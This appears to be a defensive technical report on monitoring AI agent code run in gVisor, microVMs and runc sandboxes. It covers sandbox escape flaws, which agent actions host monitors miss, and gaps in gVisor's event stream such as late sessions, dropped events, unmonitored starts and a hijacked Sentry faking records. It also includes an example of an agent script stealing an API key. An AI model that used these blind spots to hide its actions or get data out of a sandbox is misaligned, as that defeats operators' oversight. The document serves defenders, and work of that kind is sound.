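A short list of published flaws may mean that the software has few flaws or that few people have looked for them. libkrun has no published flaws, but it has also had no public fuzzing or academic study, so its clean record is almost no evidence that it is secure. Firecracker had only one published potential escape, a buffer overflow from before 2021, until two more flaws in the escape category appeared within months of each other in 2026. The Januscape flaw went unnoticed for 16 years in code that much of the cloud industry uses.

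gVisor's zero in the escape column carries more weight because people have searched for bugs. Besides the continuous fuzzing, researchers at Ant Group and Zhejiang University built a fuzzer specifically for gVisor. Cloud Hypervisor shows what can happen without such testing. Its virtual disk code contained a serious memory error, and the project had already written a fuzzing program for that code but never ran it as a matter of routine. A security researcher from Qubes OS found the error by hand. (Amazon probably fuzzes Firecracker internally, which would not show up in this comparison.)

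Reporting rules also affect the counts. gVisor's developers do not normally assign a CVE to a flaw that only lets a user become root inside the sandbox, and they may fix bugs found by their fuzzer without assigning one. Linux assigns CVEs much more freely, with around 3,500 in the same two years, far more than anyone could exploit from a container. The counts also depend on which component a flaw is attributed to. A flaw in KVM counts against Linux and not Firecracker, although every Firecracker microVM relies on KVM. Similarly, a flaw in containerd does not count against gVisor.

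Sources can disagree even about how a single flaw was found. The researchers attributed the discovery of CVE-2025-2713 to Google's internal review, but the official record in GCVE (2025) marks it as external.

Firecracker had two flaws in the escape category and gVisor had none, which is too few for a firm comparison. If the two had the same underlying rate, there would still be a one-in-four chance that both flaws were in Firecracker.

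On this evidence, Perot and Chen's claim that gVisor is "empirically-equivalent" to a virtual machine is plausible but unproven. The record doesn't show gVisor failing more often than virtual machines. It also doesn't support Google's statement that microVMs isolate more strongly, so that statement has to rest on their design. The evidence against ordinary containers is much stronger, since all four of runc's flaws were in the escape category and the shared kernel adds many more flaws.

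### How late the fixes arrive

The age of the installed version can matter more than the choice of sandbox. Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and runc normally publish a fix on the day they disclose a flaw, but products built on them may take much longer to adopt it. In May 2026, arrakis still used a Cloud Hypervisor version it had adopted 471 days earlier. It had missed 12 releases, including the fixes for both of Cloud Hypervisor's recent flaws. The self-hosted version of e2b had kept the same default Firecracker version for 399 days. daytona, which had the weakest isolation of the five, was up to date.

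gVisor works in a different order. Its developers fix a flaw, release the fix and assign a CVE much later. The fix for CVE-2025-2713 came out 370 days before the CVE, and the gaps for three other recent flaws ranged from 165 to 458 days. Andronchik and Lokhmakov consider this better for operators, who receive the fix before the flaw becomes widely known. That is true for anyone who installs new releases promptly. An operator who updates only after a security alert would have run the flawed version for a year without a warning, while the fix was visible to attackers in gVisor's public source code. gVisor users should therefore update on a schedule.

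Kernel fixes can also arrive slowly. Stable Linux versions contained the Januscape fix on July 4, 2026, but *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (Cozystack, 2026) warned Cozystack users that Talos Linux, the distribution they depend on, had not yet released a version with it. Google disclosed a container breakout called Fragnesia on GKE on May 14 and listed fixed versions for its Ubuntu machines on July 16. Ordinary containers on those machines had only partial workarounds for nine weeks, while pods under gVisor were not affected.

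## What monitoring on the host sees of a gVisor sandbox

An operator who is waiting for a fix, or who has given an agent a key it could misuse, needs a record of what the agent's code did. Many security engineers would collect that record in the host kernel, which works for ordinary containers because their processes need system calls to that kernel to open files, start programs or contact servers. Under gVisor, the system calls from the agent's code go to the Sentry instead. The usual monitoring tools keep running, but they receive little information about the code and give no warning that anything is missing.

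### The argument for the host kernel

InfoQ's *Kernel-Level Ground Truth* starts from an incident in which an attacker broke out of a container in a production Kubernetes cluster. The security team found nothing useful in its logs, because the attacker had begun by killing the logging program that ran alongside the application. Someone with root in a container can stop a monitor that runs there and empty its log files. To interfere with a monitor in the host kernel, the attacker would first have to escape. (The article also reports that replacing several older monitors with one kernel-based tool cuts the processor time spent on security by 60–80%, but it names no organization that measured this.)

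Researchers who build monitors for AI agents reason similarly. *AgentSight* (2025) relies on kernel probes because they observe an agent where it interacts with the outside world. *Agent-Warden* (2026) tracks which files each process used. It trusts the host kernel but not the agent's own software, since a prompt injection or a hallucination could make that software issue harmful calls. An agent's own log may show that it ran the tests, but not which files the tests opened.

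All of this holds only if the monitored code calls the host kernel. *Agent-Warden* covers only agents that run on host machines, and its method requires their processes to call the host kernel.

### How host monitors collect events

A host monitor is a security tool that records events in the host kernel. The oldest kind uses the Linux kernel's audit system. An administrator loads rules, such as one that covers every program start, and the kernel logs the system calls that match.

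Newer monitors mostly use eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator load small programs into the running kernel and attach them to system calls or the kernel's internal functions. The kernel checks each program first and rejects any it cannot prove safe. Falco compares the resulting events with a set of rules and raises alerts. Tetragon can also kill a process before its call completes. Tracee, from Aqua Security, collects events for security and later investigation.

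Both kinds of monitor depend on the kernel code that runs at the start and end of a system call. Debian's *syscall-common.c*, a source file from version 6.19 of the Linux kernel, shows the order:

1. The kernel gives a debugger that is following the process a chance to inspect the call.
2. It runs the process's seccomp filter, if there is one.
3. It triggers an event called sys_enter, which eBPF programs can receive.
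4. It passes the call's number and first four arguments to the audit system, if that process is under audit.
5. It does the work, then runs the audit code again and triggers a matching event called sys_exit.

Under runc, the script's calls go through all five steps. When the script starts its tests, a monitor such as Falco can record the program, its arguments, the user and the chain of parent processes. It can also record file paths and connection destinations, and it adds the names of the container and the Kubernetes pod. One of InfoQ's sample rules raises an alert whenever a container contacts the cloud metadata address.

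Attribution means linking a recorded event to the sandboxed process, and to the agent's step, that caused it. Under runc, an ordinary host monitor links the event to the process. Linking it to the agent's step takes extra work, because the kernel has no information connecting a program start to, for example, the agent's attempt to fix a failing test. *AgentLoupe* (2026) proposes keeping labels in the kernel for this purpose.

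### Where gVisor breaks the chain

When the script calls connect to reach the metadata address under Systrap, the thread's seccomp filter returns "trap", and the Sentry makes the connection in its own network stack. In the kernel source file, a trapped call returns right after the filter, before the sys_enter event and the audit code.

The host kernel never makes the connection that Falco's rule is meant to detect, so the rule raises no alert and Tetragon has no call to interrupt. Attaching an eBPF program deeper in the host kernel doesn't help either, because the kernel's functions for opening connections do not run.

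Linux deliberately runs tracing and audit after seccomp and debuggers, which can change a system call. Cook (2020) corrected this part of the kernel so that tracing and audit would record the call with those changes. Before the correction, one test had shown a call entering the kernel under one system call number and leaving under another.

In 2022, Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras wrote on Falco's blog that Falco's kernel module and eBPF probe could not monitor gVisor sandboxes either. They announced that Falco would take events from the Sentry instead.

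A few traces remain. The kernel's syscall exit path treats trapped calls like any others, so an eBPF program attached to sys_exit may receive an exit event for a call that had no entry event. This follows from the source code, but nobody appears to have published a test. The event would be of little use to an investigator because it occurs before the Sentry starts handling the call, so it cannot contain the real result.

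The kernel can also log seccomp actions. According to Linux man-pages' *seccomp(2)*, it logs a trap if the filter has logging enabled or the process is being audited. Operators should test this on their own kernel before relying on it. Even where it works, the entry gives the system call's number but not the file or address involved.

On x86-64 processors, neither trace is complete. Once gVisor has applied Bogomolov's jump shortcut to a system call instruction, calls from that instruction no longer enter the host kernel. A loop that opens a thousand files might produce one trapped call or a thousand.

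gVisor's KVM platform should leave even less. The script's calls switch straight to the Sentry through the virtualization hardware, without the seccomp trap.

### Helper processes

gVisor's *Resource Model* describes a sandbox as "an opaque process" from the host's point of view. To inspect the processes inside, an operator has to enter the sandbox, for example with the docker exec command.

The host's process list still shows some processes from the sandbox. Under Systrap, the script's instructions have to run in some host process, and according to gVisor's *package systrap*, the platform creates its own child process for each new address space (the private memory in which a program runs). When the agent's script starts its tests, the Sentry needs another address space, so the host may gain another helper process.

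A monitor might record the creation of that helper, but it would not record an execve call for the test program, because the Sentry loads the program itself. The helper therefore has no command line that mentions the tests. The number of helpers also doesn't reliably show how many programs ran, because gVisor appears to keep a pool of helpers for reuse. An investigator can learn that the sandbox was running something and roughly how much.

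### Actions that leave no host event

For each action the script takes, the host has no event, an event that names only gVisor, or a full record.

The largest group of actions leaves no trace on the host. It includes every change that the Sentry can make in its own memory, such as switching to root, mounting a filesystem inside the sandbox, sending a signal to another sandboxed process, or connecting to a local server over the loopback address. Starting a program leaves no trace either, except that an unnamed helper process occasionally appears on the host.

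The host usually doesn't see individual changes to the container's root filesystem either. By default, the Sentry keeps these changes in a temporary layer. Ranjan explains that gVisor stores the contents of all files in this layer in one large host file, which the Sentry maps into its memory. The Sentry can change a file's contents by writing to that memory, without a host system call. If the script creates 200 files and deletes 150, the host has only a single hidden file whose disk usage changes. The names of the 200 files exist only in the Sentry.

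Ranjan's speed test gives an idea of how much host activity this removed. Twenty processes created and changed files in the root filesystem as fast as they could. The run took 262.79 seconds without the temporary layer and 3.18 seconds with it. Most of the saving came from skipping requests to the Gofer and calls to the host kernel. A monitor would have recorded those host calls.

Reading can also leave little or no record on the host. The Sentry keeps a copy of the directory tree in memory, so the script can often check a file's size or date without a new host call. If the operator supplies data as an EROFS image, the host may record that gVisor opened the image, but not which of its files the script read.

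### Events that name only gVisor

When the script reads the API key from the mounted folder, the host kernel has to open a file. With directfs on, the Sentry makes that openat call itself (gVisor, 2023). The host monitor can record the file and the time, but its record lists the Sentry as the process responsible.

If the operator turns directfs off, the Gofer opens the file. gVisor starts one Gofer for each container but only one Sentry for each sandbox, and one sandbox may hold several containers from a Kubernetes pod. An event from the Gofer should therefore identify the container, while an event from the Sentry identifies only the pod.

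Some host events do not correspond to anything the script did. Because other programs may change a mounted folder, gVisor by default keeps checking its cached copy of the directory tree against the host. Each check can produce a file event even if the script has not requested that file again. Conversely, a program can map a mounted file into memory and then read or change it without further system calls. A host monitor does not see those accesses under either gVisor or runc.

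Monitoring on the host loses more detail about network traffic. gVisor gives the Sentry a single raw packet socket when the sandbox starts, and all outside traffic passes through that socket. When sandboxed code opens a connection, a monitor that watches system calls sees no new socket and no connect call with a destination. Network flow logs and other tools can still get the destination from the packets.

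The host calls that Andronchik and Lokhmakov counted over 100 runs of each test job show what remains:

| Traced process | Host calls, light job | Host calls, heavy job | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker | 15,652 | 16,658 | 6% |
| gVisor's Sentry | 74,592 | 1,300,859 | 17-fold |
| runc container | 59,705 | 908,163 | 15-fold |

The Sentry's host calls rose steeply with the heavier work, so a monitor can tell a busy gVisor sandbox from a quiet one. It is harder to tell what the program is doing, because the heavy job's roughly 13,000 host calls per run mixed the Sentry's own housekeeping with work it did for the program. An operator who logged all of them would store more events than under runc and learn much less about the program.

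Under gVisor, the Sentry handles some of the sandboxed program's system calls, such as getpid, without making any host call, so those calls don't appear in the host trace. The program's activity does affect the trace, but Andronchik and Lokhmakov overstate this when they write that all of the program's system calls appear there.

The simplest way to improve attribution is to give each agent session its own sandbox. Each sandbox has one Sentry, so an event that names a Sentry can then be traced to one session. If the agent also runs one command at a time, an investigator can match events to commands by time. Those times should come from the host, because gVisor sets the sandbox's clock from the host's at startup but shares no state with it afterwards, and sandboxed code with the right capability can change the sandbox's clock.

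### What the host records in full

gVisor does not hide anything that happens outside the sandbox. A host monitor has a complete record when the container manager starts runsc, when an administrator edits the mounted folder, or when a developer later runs the code that the agent wrote.

Some agent platforms run each of the agent's commands with `docker exec`. If they use Docker's command-line program on the host, the monitor records that program and its arguments, which include the command meant for the sandbox. The monitor would capture a command to run a test script, for example, but not the programs that the script starts. A platform that sends the same request through Docker's API would not leave this record, so it should log the commands itself.

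The agent's control software may also run on the host, with only its scripts in gVisor. *AgentSight* can intercept encrypted traffic as well as system calls, which lets it connect what an agent was asked to do with what the machine did. In this arrangement, it should still record the conversation with the model, including the text of any script the model wrote, but it would miss most of what the script did. Saving a copy of every script usefully supplements the host's records, though the copy does not show which branches ran or what a downloaded library did.

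### MicroVMs

A microVM similarly hides the script's actions from the host, because the guest kernel handles the script's system calls. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's trace, Firecracker's host calls hardly changed between an echo command and a program that loaded two data libraries. A monitor that saw only those calls would have had trouble telling the two jobs apart.

How much a monitor on the host can record about file access depends on how the guest gets its files. With a virtual disk, as in Firecracker, the monitor can record reads and writes of numbered blocks in a disk image. The guest kernel may also serve later reads from its own cache, without involving the host. With a shared folder, as Kata Containers offers with Cloud Hypervisor, software on the host opens the real file. The monitor can then record the path, but it attributes the access to the file-sharing software, much as it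 attributes access under gVisor to the Sentry or the Gofer.

MicroVMs have one advantage for logging, which is that the guest has a real Linux kernel. An operator may be able to run the audit system or an eBPF monitor inside the guest and record all of the script's system calls. But sandboxed code that takes over the guest kernel could tamper with the monitor, so the operator would have to send its records out of the guest as they are created.

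### The example script on the host

The table applies this to the agent script that tests a project and uploads a report. It assumes default gVisor settings and a microVM with a shared project folder. No published test appears to have run such a script in all three and compared the host's records, so the table marks the entries inferred from the design alone.

| Step | runc | Default gVisor | MicroVM | Attribution |
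|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the API key from the mounted folder | openat by the script, with the path | openat by the Sentry, with the path (inferred) | Open by the file-sharing software (inferred) | Process under runc; sandbox at best in the others |
| 2. Start the tests | clone and execve, with the command line | At most a new helper process with no test program named (inferred) | Nothing (inferred) | Process under runc; lost in the others |
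| 3. Delete a temporary file | unlinkat, if the monitor covers deletions | Nothing (inferred) | Block writes at most, or a deletion by the file-sharing software if it also serves the root filesystem (inferred) | Process under runc; lost under gVisor; sandbox at best in a microVM |
| 4. Write the report to the mounted folder | openat and write by the script | openat and write by the Sentry (inferred) | Open and write by the file-sharing software (inferred) | Process under runc; sandbox at best in the others |
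| 5. Upload the report | socket, connect with the destination, and sendto | Raw packets from the Sentry, with no connect call (inferred) | Packets from the VMM (inferred) | Process under runc; sandbox in the others |

With gVisor, an investigator could establish that something in this sandbox opened the key, that something wrote a report, and that packets then left. That may be enough if the sandbox ran only this one script. But if it ran for a week and the agent installed forty packages, the investigator could not tell which program read the key.

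None of the three alone would reveal the theft of the key, because the system calls stay the same and host monitors seldom record the contents of files and messages. Under runc, the operator would at least know which process opened the key and where it connected. That narrows the search once someone has noticed the theft, for instance after a stranger uses the key.

### Settings that change the host's records

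Operators can change some of these results through gVisor's configuration. The effects below follow from gVisor's documentation and not from a comparison of actual logs:

| Setting | Effect on the host's records | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| `--directfs=false` | The Gofer opens mounted files, which can identify the container | Slower file access |
| `--overlay2=none` | Changes to the root filesystem cause host file events, still without the script's identity | Much slower for programs that create many files |
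| `--overlay2=all:memory` | Changes to mounted folders also stop reaching the host | Results disappear with the container |
| `--file-access-mounts=exclusive` | Fewer repeated checks of mounted files | Wrong data if another program changes the folder |
| EROFS image | Reads of individual files cause no host events | Suits only data that never changes |
| `--network=host` | socket and connect events appear, with destinations, under gVisor's name | Exposes Linux's network code to the script |

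Protection and logging pull in opposite directions in several of these rows. A temporary layer over every mount prevents a careless script from deleting the project, and it also removes the host's record of the attempt. Turning off the layer over the root filesystem brings file events back, but Ranjan's stress test suggests a heavy cost for some workloads. (gVisor did not yet use directfs by default at the time of that test, so the cost is probably lower now.)

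Host networking would make connect events visible on the host, but it would also expose Linux's network code to the sandbox. The Sentry would still handle all calls unrelated to the network, according to a reply in *Gvisor and network=host*, a thread on gVisor's mailing list. In the example, the setting would therefore recover only the upload. Packet-level logs can supply the destinations without that exposure, so better records are not a good enough reason to use host networking.

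Turning off directfs is the most justified change in the table because it slightly improves attribution in pods with several containers and also tightens the Sentry's filter. However, no combination of these flags lets an operator determine which program opened a file.

### Resource use

Host monitoring still reliably measures a sandbox's resource use. All of the Sentry's threads and memory count toward the container's cgroup. The operator can set limits on the cgroup, adjust them while the sandbox runs, and receive warnings when memory runs short. The host's figures are more accurate than those inside the sandbox, where gVisor's memory statistics are approximations.

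Linux reports ordinary program memory as "anon" and shared memory as "shmem". gVisor keeps all of the sandboxed programs' memory in one in-memory file, so Linux counts it as shmem, or as file memory on some kernel versions. An alert written for runc containers that checks only the anon figure won't fire while a script uses up the machine's memory. The total in memory.current is correct, and the command runsc usage gives gVisor's own breakdown.

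Processor time can reveal misuse without any record of system calls. When every program in a sandbox is idle, the Sentry turns off its timers and uses almost no processor time. If a sandbox has kept two cores busy for hours while its agent was supposedly waiting for a user's reply, an operator should investigate. The cause may be a harmless bug, like the tmux loop that Tencent's engineers fixed, or a program that should not be running there.

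Systrap's helper processes count toward the sandbox's process limit on the host, so that limit is also worth checking. A sudden rise in the number of helper processes may mean that the script has started many programs.

### The Sentry as an alarm

An escape can be easier to detect on a gVisor host than on a host running ordinary containers. Containers under runc routinely start new programs, so the monitor's rules have to separate bad starts from thousands of good ones. But the Sentry should never execute a program once the sandbox is running, and by default it should not create or connect a host socket.

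The seccomp filter kills a Sentry that attempts a forbidden call. The kill happens before the sys_enter event, so a monitor such as Falco may never receive the attempt as an ordinary event. According to the Linux man-pages, the kernel records the kill in its seccomp log as long as the action is listed in /proc/sys/kernel/seccomp/actions_logged, so operators should check that it is. The process that started the sandbox can also detect the kill, because the sandbox ends as though a SIGSYS signal had killed it.

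This leads to four events worth an alert on a gVisor host:

- The kernel kills a Sentry for breaking its seccomp filter.
- A running Sentry executes a program on the host.
- A running Sentry creates or connects a host socket, unless the operator has chosen host networking.
- A Sentry opens a file outside the folders that belong to its container.

A kill means gVisor's second layer of defense stopped the call. A successful program start is far more serious, because the filter should have prevented it. Systrap's helper processes constantly trigger seccomp traps in normal operation, so the alert should fire on kills and ignore traps.

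With directfs on, the filter has to permit openat and can't check the path, so only Linux's filesystem isolation keeps the Sentry within the container's files. An eBPF monitor can read the path, so the alert on files gives the operator an independent check on that isolation.

Operators could also alert on any host call that a Sentry does not normally make. In Andronchik and Lokhmakov's heavier job, the Sentry used 41 of the 84 calls that its filter allows, so the other 43 might warrant an alert. But two harmless jobs are too small a sample for a baseline. Real agents run compilers, databases and package managers, each of which may lead the Sentry to make calls that neither job triggered. It would be sensible to record host calls from a few weeks of normal use before setting the alerts.

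Some alerts will be false alarms. The Sentry has to re-execute itself during setup, so the rules should apply only once the sandbox is running. An ordinary gVisor bug can also cause the Sentry to make a forbidden call and be killed. These events should be rare enough to investigate individually, though there are no published figures on how often they occur or how many real attacks they would catch. An attacker who takes over a Sentry and makes only permitted calls would not trigger the alerts on kills, program starts or sockets.

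Escapes that bypass the Sentry may be easier to record. If an attacker used the containerd flaws of June 2026 to run commands on the host, a host monitor would record those commands like any other program, probably with containerd or one of its helpers among the parent processes.

All these alerts depend on the host kernel still being trustworthy. An attacker who controls it can switch off the monitor or change its records. The monitor should send its events to another machine as they occur, so that the first signs of an escape are off the host before the attacker can delete them.

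## What gVisor's own event stream records

The Sentry has the details that a host monitor misses: which process made a call, with which arguments, and whether it succeeded. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes a feature that sends these details to a monitoring process outside the sandbox. One monitor can serve many sandboxes.

gVisor's developers built the feature mainly to detect attacks. Voznika (2022), in *Threat Detection in gVisor*, gave the example of a web server that an attacker has taken over. The attacker writes a script to /tmp and makes it executable. A web server has no reason to do that, so the monitor raises an alert, and it can also kill the container. A coding agent writes and runs new scripts all day, so the same rule would produce constant false alarms. For agents, the events are probably more useful as a record to search later.

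### Trace points

A trace point is a place in the Sentry's code that can report an action. gVisor's *seccheck* package implements trace points, and its documentation (pkg.go.dev, 2025) includes a sample listing of 973. For example, container/start reports a new container, and sentry/clone reports a new process. Most points belong to system calls and come in pairs, such as syscall/openat/enter and syscall/openat/exit. The exit event adds the call's result.

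gVisor has a raw event for every system call, with the call's number and its six arguments as plain numbers. For many calls it also has a detailed event with named fields. The difference matters most for file paths. A program that opens a file gives the kernel the address in memory where the path is stored. The raw event contains only that address, but the detailed event contains the path.

Two groups of fields are off unless the operator enables them. Context fields record the time, process ID, process name, user, working directory and container. Optional fields, such as the full path behind a file descriptor, are larger or take more work to collect. When a program starts, the Sentry can also report its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint of the file's exact contents, which would let an investigator check whether a program named pytest really was pytest.

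### How an event leaves the sandbox

The operator lists the wanted points in a session, along with the sinks that should receive their events. gVisor has two sinks. The null sink discards everything and exists for testing. The remote sink sends events to a monitor:

1. The monitor creates a Unix socket, which lets processes on one machine exchange data through a socket file, and waits for connections.
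2. When a sandbox starts, gVisor opens a connection to that socket, and the two sides check that they use the same version of the protocol.
3. The sandboxed program does something for which the operator has turned on a trace point.
4. The Sentry fills in the fields, packs them in a compact binary format called Protocol Buffers and writes the message to the socket.
5. The monitor unpacks the message, then stores it or compares it with its rules.

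The Sentry's seccomp filter normally blocks it from creating sockets. Judging by the package's functions, runsc opens the connection and passes the file descriptor to the Sentry, so the filter doesn't have to allow socket creation.

### A configuration for the example script

This session would cover the five steps of the script that tests a project and uploads a report:

```json
{
  "trace_session": {
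    "name": "Default",
    "points": [
      {"name": "sentry/clone",
       "context_fields": ["time", "container_id", "group_id", "process_name"]},
      {"name": "syscall/execve/enter",
       "context_fields": ["time", "container_id", "group_id", "process_name"]},
      {"name": "syscall/openat/exit",
       "optional_fields": ["fd_path"],
       "context_fields": ["time", "container_id", "group_id", "process_name", "cwd"]},
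      {"name": "syscall/sysno/263/enter",
       "context_fields": ["time", "container_id", "group_id", "process_name"]},
      {"name": "syscall/connect/enter",
       "context_fields": ["time", "container_id", "group_id", "process_name"]}
    ],
    "sinks": [
      {"name": "remote",
       "config": {"endpoint": "/run/gvisor_events.sock", "retries": 3}}
    ]
  }
}
```

The field group_id is the process ID. Number 263 is the raw event for unlinkat on x86-64 processors, for versions of gVisor that have no detailed event for deletions. The expected records below follow from the definitions of the events and not from an actual run:

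| Step | Event | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the API key | openat | The script's process, the key file's path and whether the file opened |
| 2. Start the tests | clone, execve | The parent process, the new process, the test program and its arguments |
| 3. Delete a temporary file | Raw event 263 | The process and the fact of a deletion, but no file name |
| 4. Write the report | openat | The script's process, the report's path and a flag for writing |
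| 5. Upload the report | connect | The script's process and the server's address |

The package's documentation includes a real run of a simpler program, in which the bash shell starts the sleep command every five seconds. The records show process 1, named bash, making a fork call. The Sentry then reports a new process, number 110, which makes an execve call for /bin/sleep with the argument 5. Process 110 is still named bash during this call because it has not yet become sleep. An investigator can follow the process numbers from parent to child to learn which script started which program.

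The events still don't show which of the agent's steps caused them, because the Sentry has no information about the agent's reasoning. Voznika mentions that a monitor can identify processes started in the container from outside, as docker exec does. If the agent's platform runs every command that way, each command starts a new group of events, and the platform's command log can supply the reason for each command.

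Like the host's records, this session would not show the theft of the API key, because the theft changes only the report's contents. The package's documentation gives the data a program reads or writes as an example of an optional field. `runsc trace metadata` lists the fields each event offers in the installed version. Even if the data is available, collecting it would copy every secret the agent handles into the log.

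### Where the record can have gaps

gVisor sends nothing until an operator creates a session, and then it reports only the points in that session. An incomplete list is easy to write because Linux often has several calls for one job. Older programs may open a file with open or creat, and a session that lists only openat misses them. For new processes, sentry/clone avoids the problem. In the sample run it reported the new process although bash had used fork.

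The `ignore_missing` setting makes gVisor skip any point or field it does not recognize, so that one configuration can work with both old and new versions. It can also hide misspelled names, so operators who need a complete record should leave it off and check the names against `runsc trace metadata` after each upgrade.

An event may be nearly useless without its context fields, because it might show that a process opened a file but not which process, or in which container. If the script opens report.txt without giving the directory, the event contains only that name, and the investigator needs the working directory or the optional fd_path field to work out the full path. The configuration above turns on both.

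#### Sessions that start too late

An operator can add a trace session to a running sandbox with `runsc trace create`, but the monitor receives no earlier events. An agent's script may finish in under a second, so even a short delay could leave the monitor with no record of it. To avoid this, the operator can put the session configuration in a file and pass it to runsc with the `--pod-init-config` flag, so that gVisor creates the session before the program starts.

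#### Dropped events

If the monitor reads events more slowly than a busy sandbox produces them, the Sentry retries each write a set number of times and drops the event if none succeeds. It doubles the wait between attempts each time, up to a maximum that the operator can set.

More retries mean fewer lost events but can slow down the program. If the first wait is one millisecond and the operator allows ten retries, the waits add up to 1,023 milliseconds without a lower maximum, so a single event could hold up the program for about a second. A maximum of 10 milliseconds per wait reduces the total to 75 milliseconds. Many sandboxes may share a monitor, so one slow monitor could delay them all.

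Every message includes a count of the events dropped so far, according to gVisor's *package wire* (2025). The monitor should raise an alert whenever this count changes. A fixed threshold is less reliable because the count returns to zero after about 4.3 billion. The count shows how many events were lost but not which ones, and it arrives only with the next message that gets through. If the monitor has stopped responding, an operator can still get the count on the host with `runsc trace list`.

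A session with fewer trace points is less likely to drop events. Reads and writes are usually the most frequent calls, and recording only when each file is opened is often enough. However, a record that a program opened the key file does not prove that it read the key.

#### Sandboxes without a monitor

By default, a container does not start if gVisor cannot reach the monitor. If an operator sets ignore_setup_error, the container starts anyway and the agent's code runs with no event record. A company that must account for what its agents do should keep the default. A company that cannot accept an outage can use ignore_setup_error, compare the list of running sandboxes with the monitor's open connections, and investigate any sandbox without a connection.

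The monitor may also crash while sandboxes are running. The protocol's description covers connecting at startup but not reconnecting, so operators should test what happens when they restart the monitor. They may have to delete and recreate the session in every running sandbox.

#### One session at a time

Each sandbox can have only one session, which must be named Default, so two security products cannot each set up their own. An engineer who wants other events for debugging has to replace the session and restore it afterwards. It is simpler to have one monitor receive all events and pass copies to whoever needs them.

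The monitor's connection closes both when someone deletes a session and when a sandbox shuts down normally. A closed connection from a sandbox that is still running should therefore trigger an alert.

The single-session limit and the other settings described here are from the September 2025 version of the package and may change in later releases. In any version, running a harmless command in each new sandbox and confirming that its record arrives with the expected fields tests for most of the gaps.

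### Detection without blocking

According to gVisor's *package remote* (2025), the remote sink sends events asynchronously. The Sentry may pause to retry a write, but it does not wait for a response from the monitor. After the initial handshake, the monitor only reads from the socket, so it cannot block a call.

For certain events, the Sentry makes the reported operation fail if a sink returns an error. A developer could therefore write a sink that blocks forbidden actions, but neither of the two existing sinks does so. Such a sink would also run inside the Sentry, where a mistake could weaken the sandbox.

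A monitor can still kill the container after a suspicious event. That may be soon enough to protect most of a large database, but probably not an API key. Read-only mounts, narrow credentials and network rules are needed to block the action itself.

### When an attacker controls the Sentry

A script with root in the sandbox cannot stop the event stream, because the monitor runs outside the sandbox, where the script cannot kill it. But the Sentry writes the events, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry could stop them or fake harmless ones.

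Events that the monitor received before the Sentry was compromised remain trustworthy, provided the monitor has stored them where the Sentry cannot reach them. They may include the attacker's preparations, such as downloading a tool. The Sentry reports an enter event before it carries out a call, so the last reliable event could record the call that triggered the flaw. Operators who want that evidence should enable enter events as well as exit events for file and network calls.

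From then on, the host alerts on the Sentry's own behavior matter more. The two kinds of monitoring cover different stages of an attack, so operators should run both if they can.

A hijacked Sentry could also attack the monitor by sending it malformed messages. gVisor's developers advise anyone writing a monitor to assume that an attacker controls the Sentry, check all input and set a fixed size limit for every field. Each sandbox has its own connection, so a malicious sandbox cannot corrupt another's messages. Running the monitor with few privileges would also be sensible, because an attacker who compromised a monitor with root on the host could get around the Sentry's seccomp filter.

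### Falco's support and its removal

For almost four years, Falco was the easiest way to use the event stream. Sysdig's *gVisor users can now run Falco for increased security and alerting* named Mercari as a company that would benefit. Mercari, an online marketplace, already used Falco to detect threats and log container activity.

Falco added support for gVisor in version 0.32.1, released in July 2022. Guerra explained in *Falco 0.32.1* that Falco could apply the same rules to gVisor's events as it used elsewhere. When Guerra and colleagues tested this by creating a file in /bin inside a sandbox, Falco produced an alert with the command, user, parent process and container image.

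Falco's *gVisor* page states that gVisor does not support all of Falco's events, though it covers the most important ones in the default rules. The page's sample alert is for a command that reads the system's password file. The alert has no value for the parent process, although the user typed the command into a shell.

Falco's default rules also suited coding agents poorly because they flag package installation, which an agent may do several times an hour. In gVisor's tutorial, running the package manager apt sets off an alert because production containers seldom install software. When apt installs a package, its helper programs set off further alerts by reading the password file and writing to protected directories.

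Falco's maintainers once planned to move gVisor support into a plugin "sooner or later", as Falco's notes for version 0.41.0 put it. Instead they deprecated it in version 0.43.0, in January 2026. In the release notes, Falco's maintainers gave three reasons:

- There was evidence that few people used it.
- gVisor did not supply all the information that Falco's events need.
- It tied Falco to the Protocol Buffers software, which slowed down builds and took work to maintain.

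Falco (2026) removed gVisor support in version 0.44.0, on May 26. None of the three reasons for the removal is a security flaw in the event stream, which gVisor's developers still offer. But low use is still a concern, because fewer people will notice missing events.

After an upgrade to Falco 0.44.0, Falco does not start if its configuration still contains the old gVisor settings. The sandboxes have a separate configuration, which may still point to Falco's socket. With nothing listening there, new containers either fail to start or, if the operator turned on ignore_setup_error, start without event logging. The second outcome is worse for an investigator because nothing appears broken.

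Falco's *Specific Environments* encourages gVisor users to switch to another event source, such as Falco's modern eBPF probe. That probe monitors the host, so switching to it gets Falco running again but does not restore the lost events. Staying on version 0.43.0 would keep them, but only as a stopgap, because its documentation is no longer maintained.

### What can receive the events now

The cloud security company Upwind sells a sensor that reads gVisor's event stream. In *Unlock runtime visibility for gVisor sandboxed containers*, Upwind promises "real-time visibility into container behavior". Its setup instructions show two reasons to check the vendor's claim.

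Upwind's sensor watches a directory on the host for new gVisor containers and creates a session after it finds one. The program may already be running by then, so a short script could finish unrecorded. An operator could avoid this by passing runsc the session configuration at startup, with Upwind's socket as the destination, if the sensor accepts such connections.

The other reason is that Upwind's sample session reports only new processes and program starts. For the example script, that session would record the tests but not the key file, the deletion, the report or the upload. The operator can add more points to the session, but should ask Upwind which events the sensor can interpret. gVisor support is also off by default and requires a separate version of the sensor.

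Operators can also write their own monitor. gVisor supplies an example that accepts connections from sandboxes and prints every event, along with a matching configuration file. To produce a dependable log, a monitor must also validate its input, keep up with busy sandboxes, watch the count of dropped events and send the records to another machine. gVisor's developers provide a tool that saves a stream and replays it, so a team can test its monitor without starting sandboxes. They try to keep new versions compatible with existing monitors, which should ignore event types they do not recognize.

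A custom monitor is a reasonable choice for a company that runs agents at scale, because it can store the events next to the platform's own record of each session. A small team may find one hard to justify and could start by recording new processes, program starts, file openings and connections, which produce far fewer events than a full trace.

Google Cloud's *Container Threat Detection overview* describes Google's threat detector for GKE as a service that monitors machines running Container-Optimized OS, Google's Linux system for containers. That does not establish whether the detector receives events from inside gVisor pods. To find out, a customer who depends on it should run one of its harmless test cases in both an ordinary pod and a gVisor pod, then compare the findings.

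### Debug and strace logs

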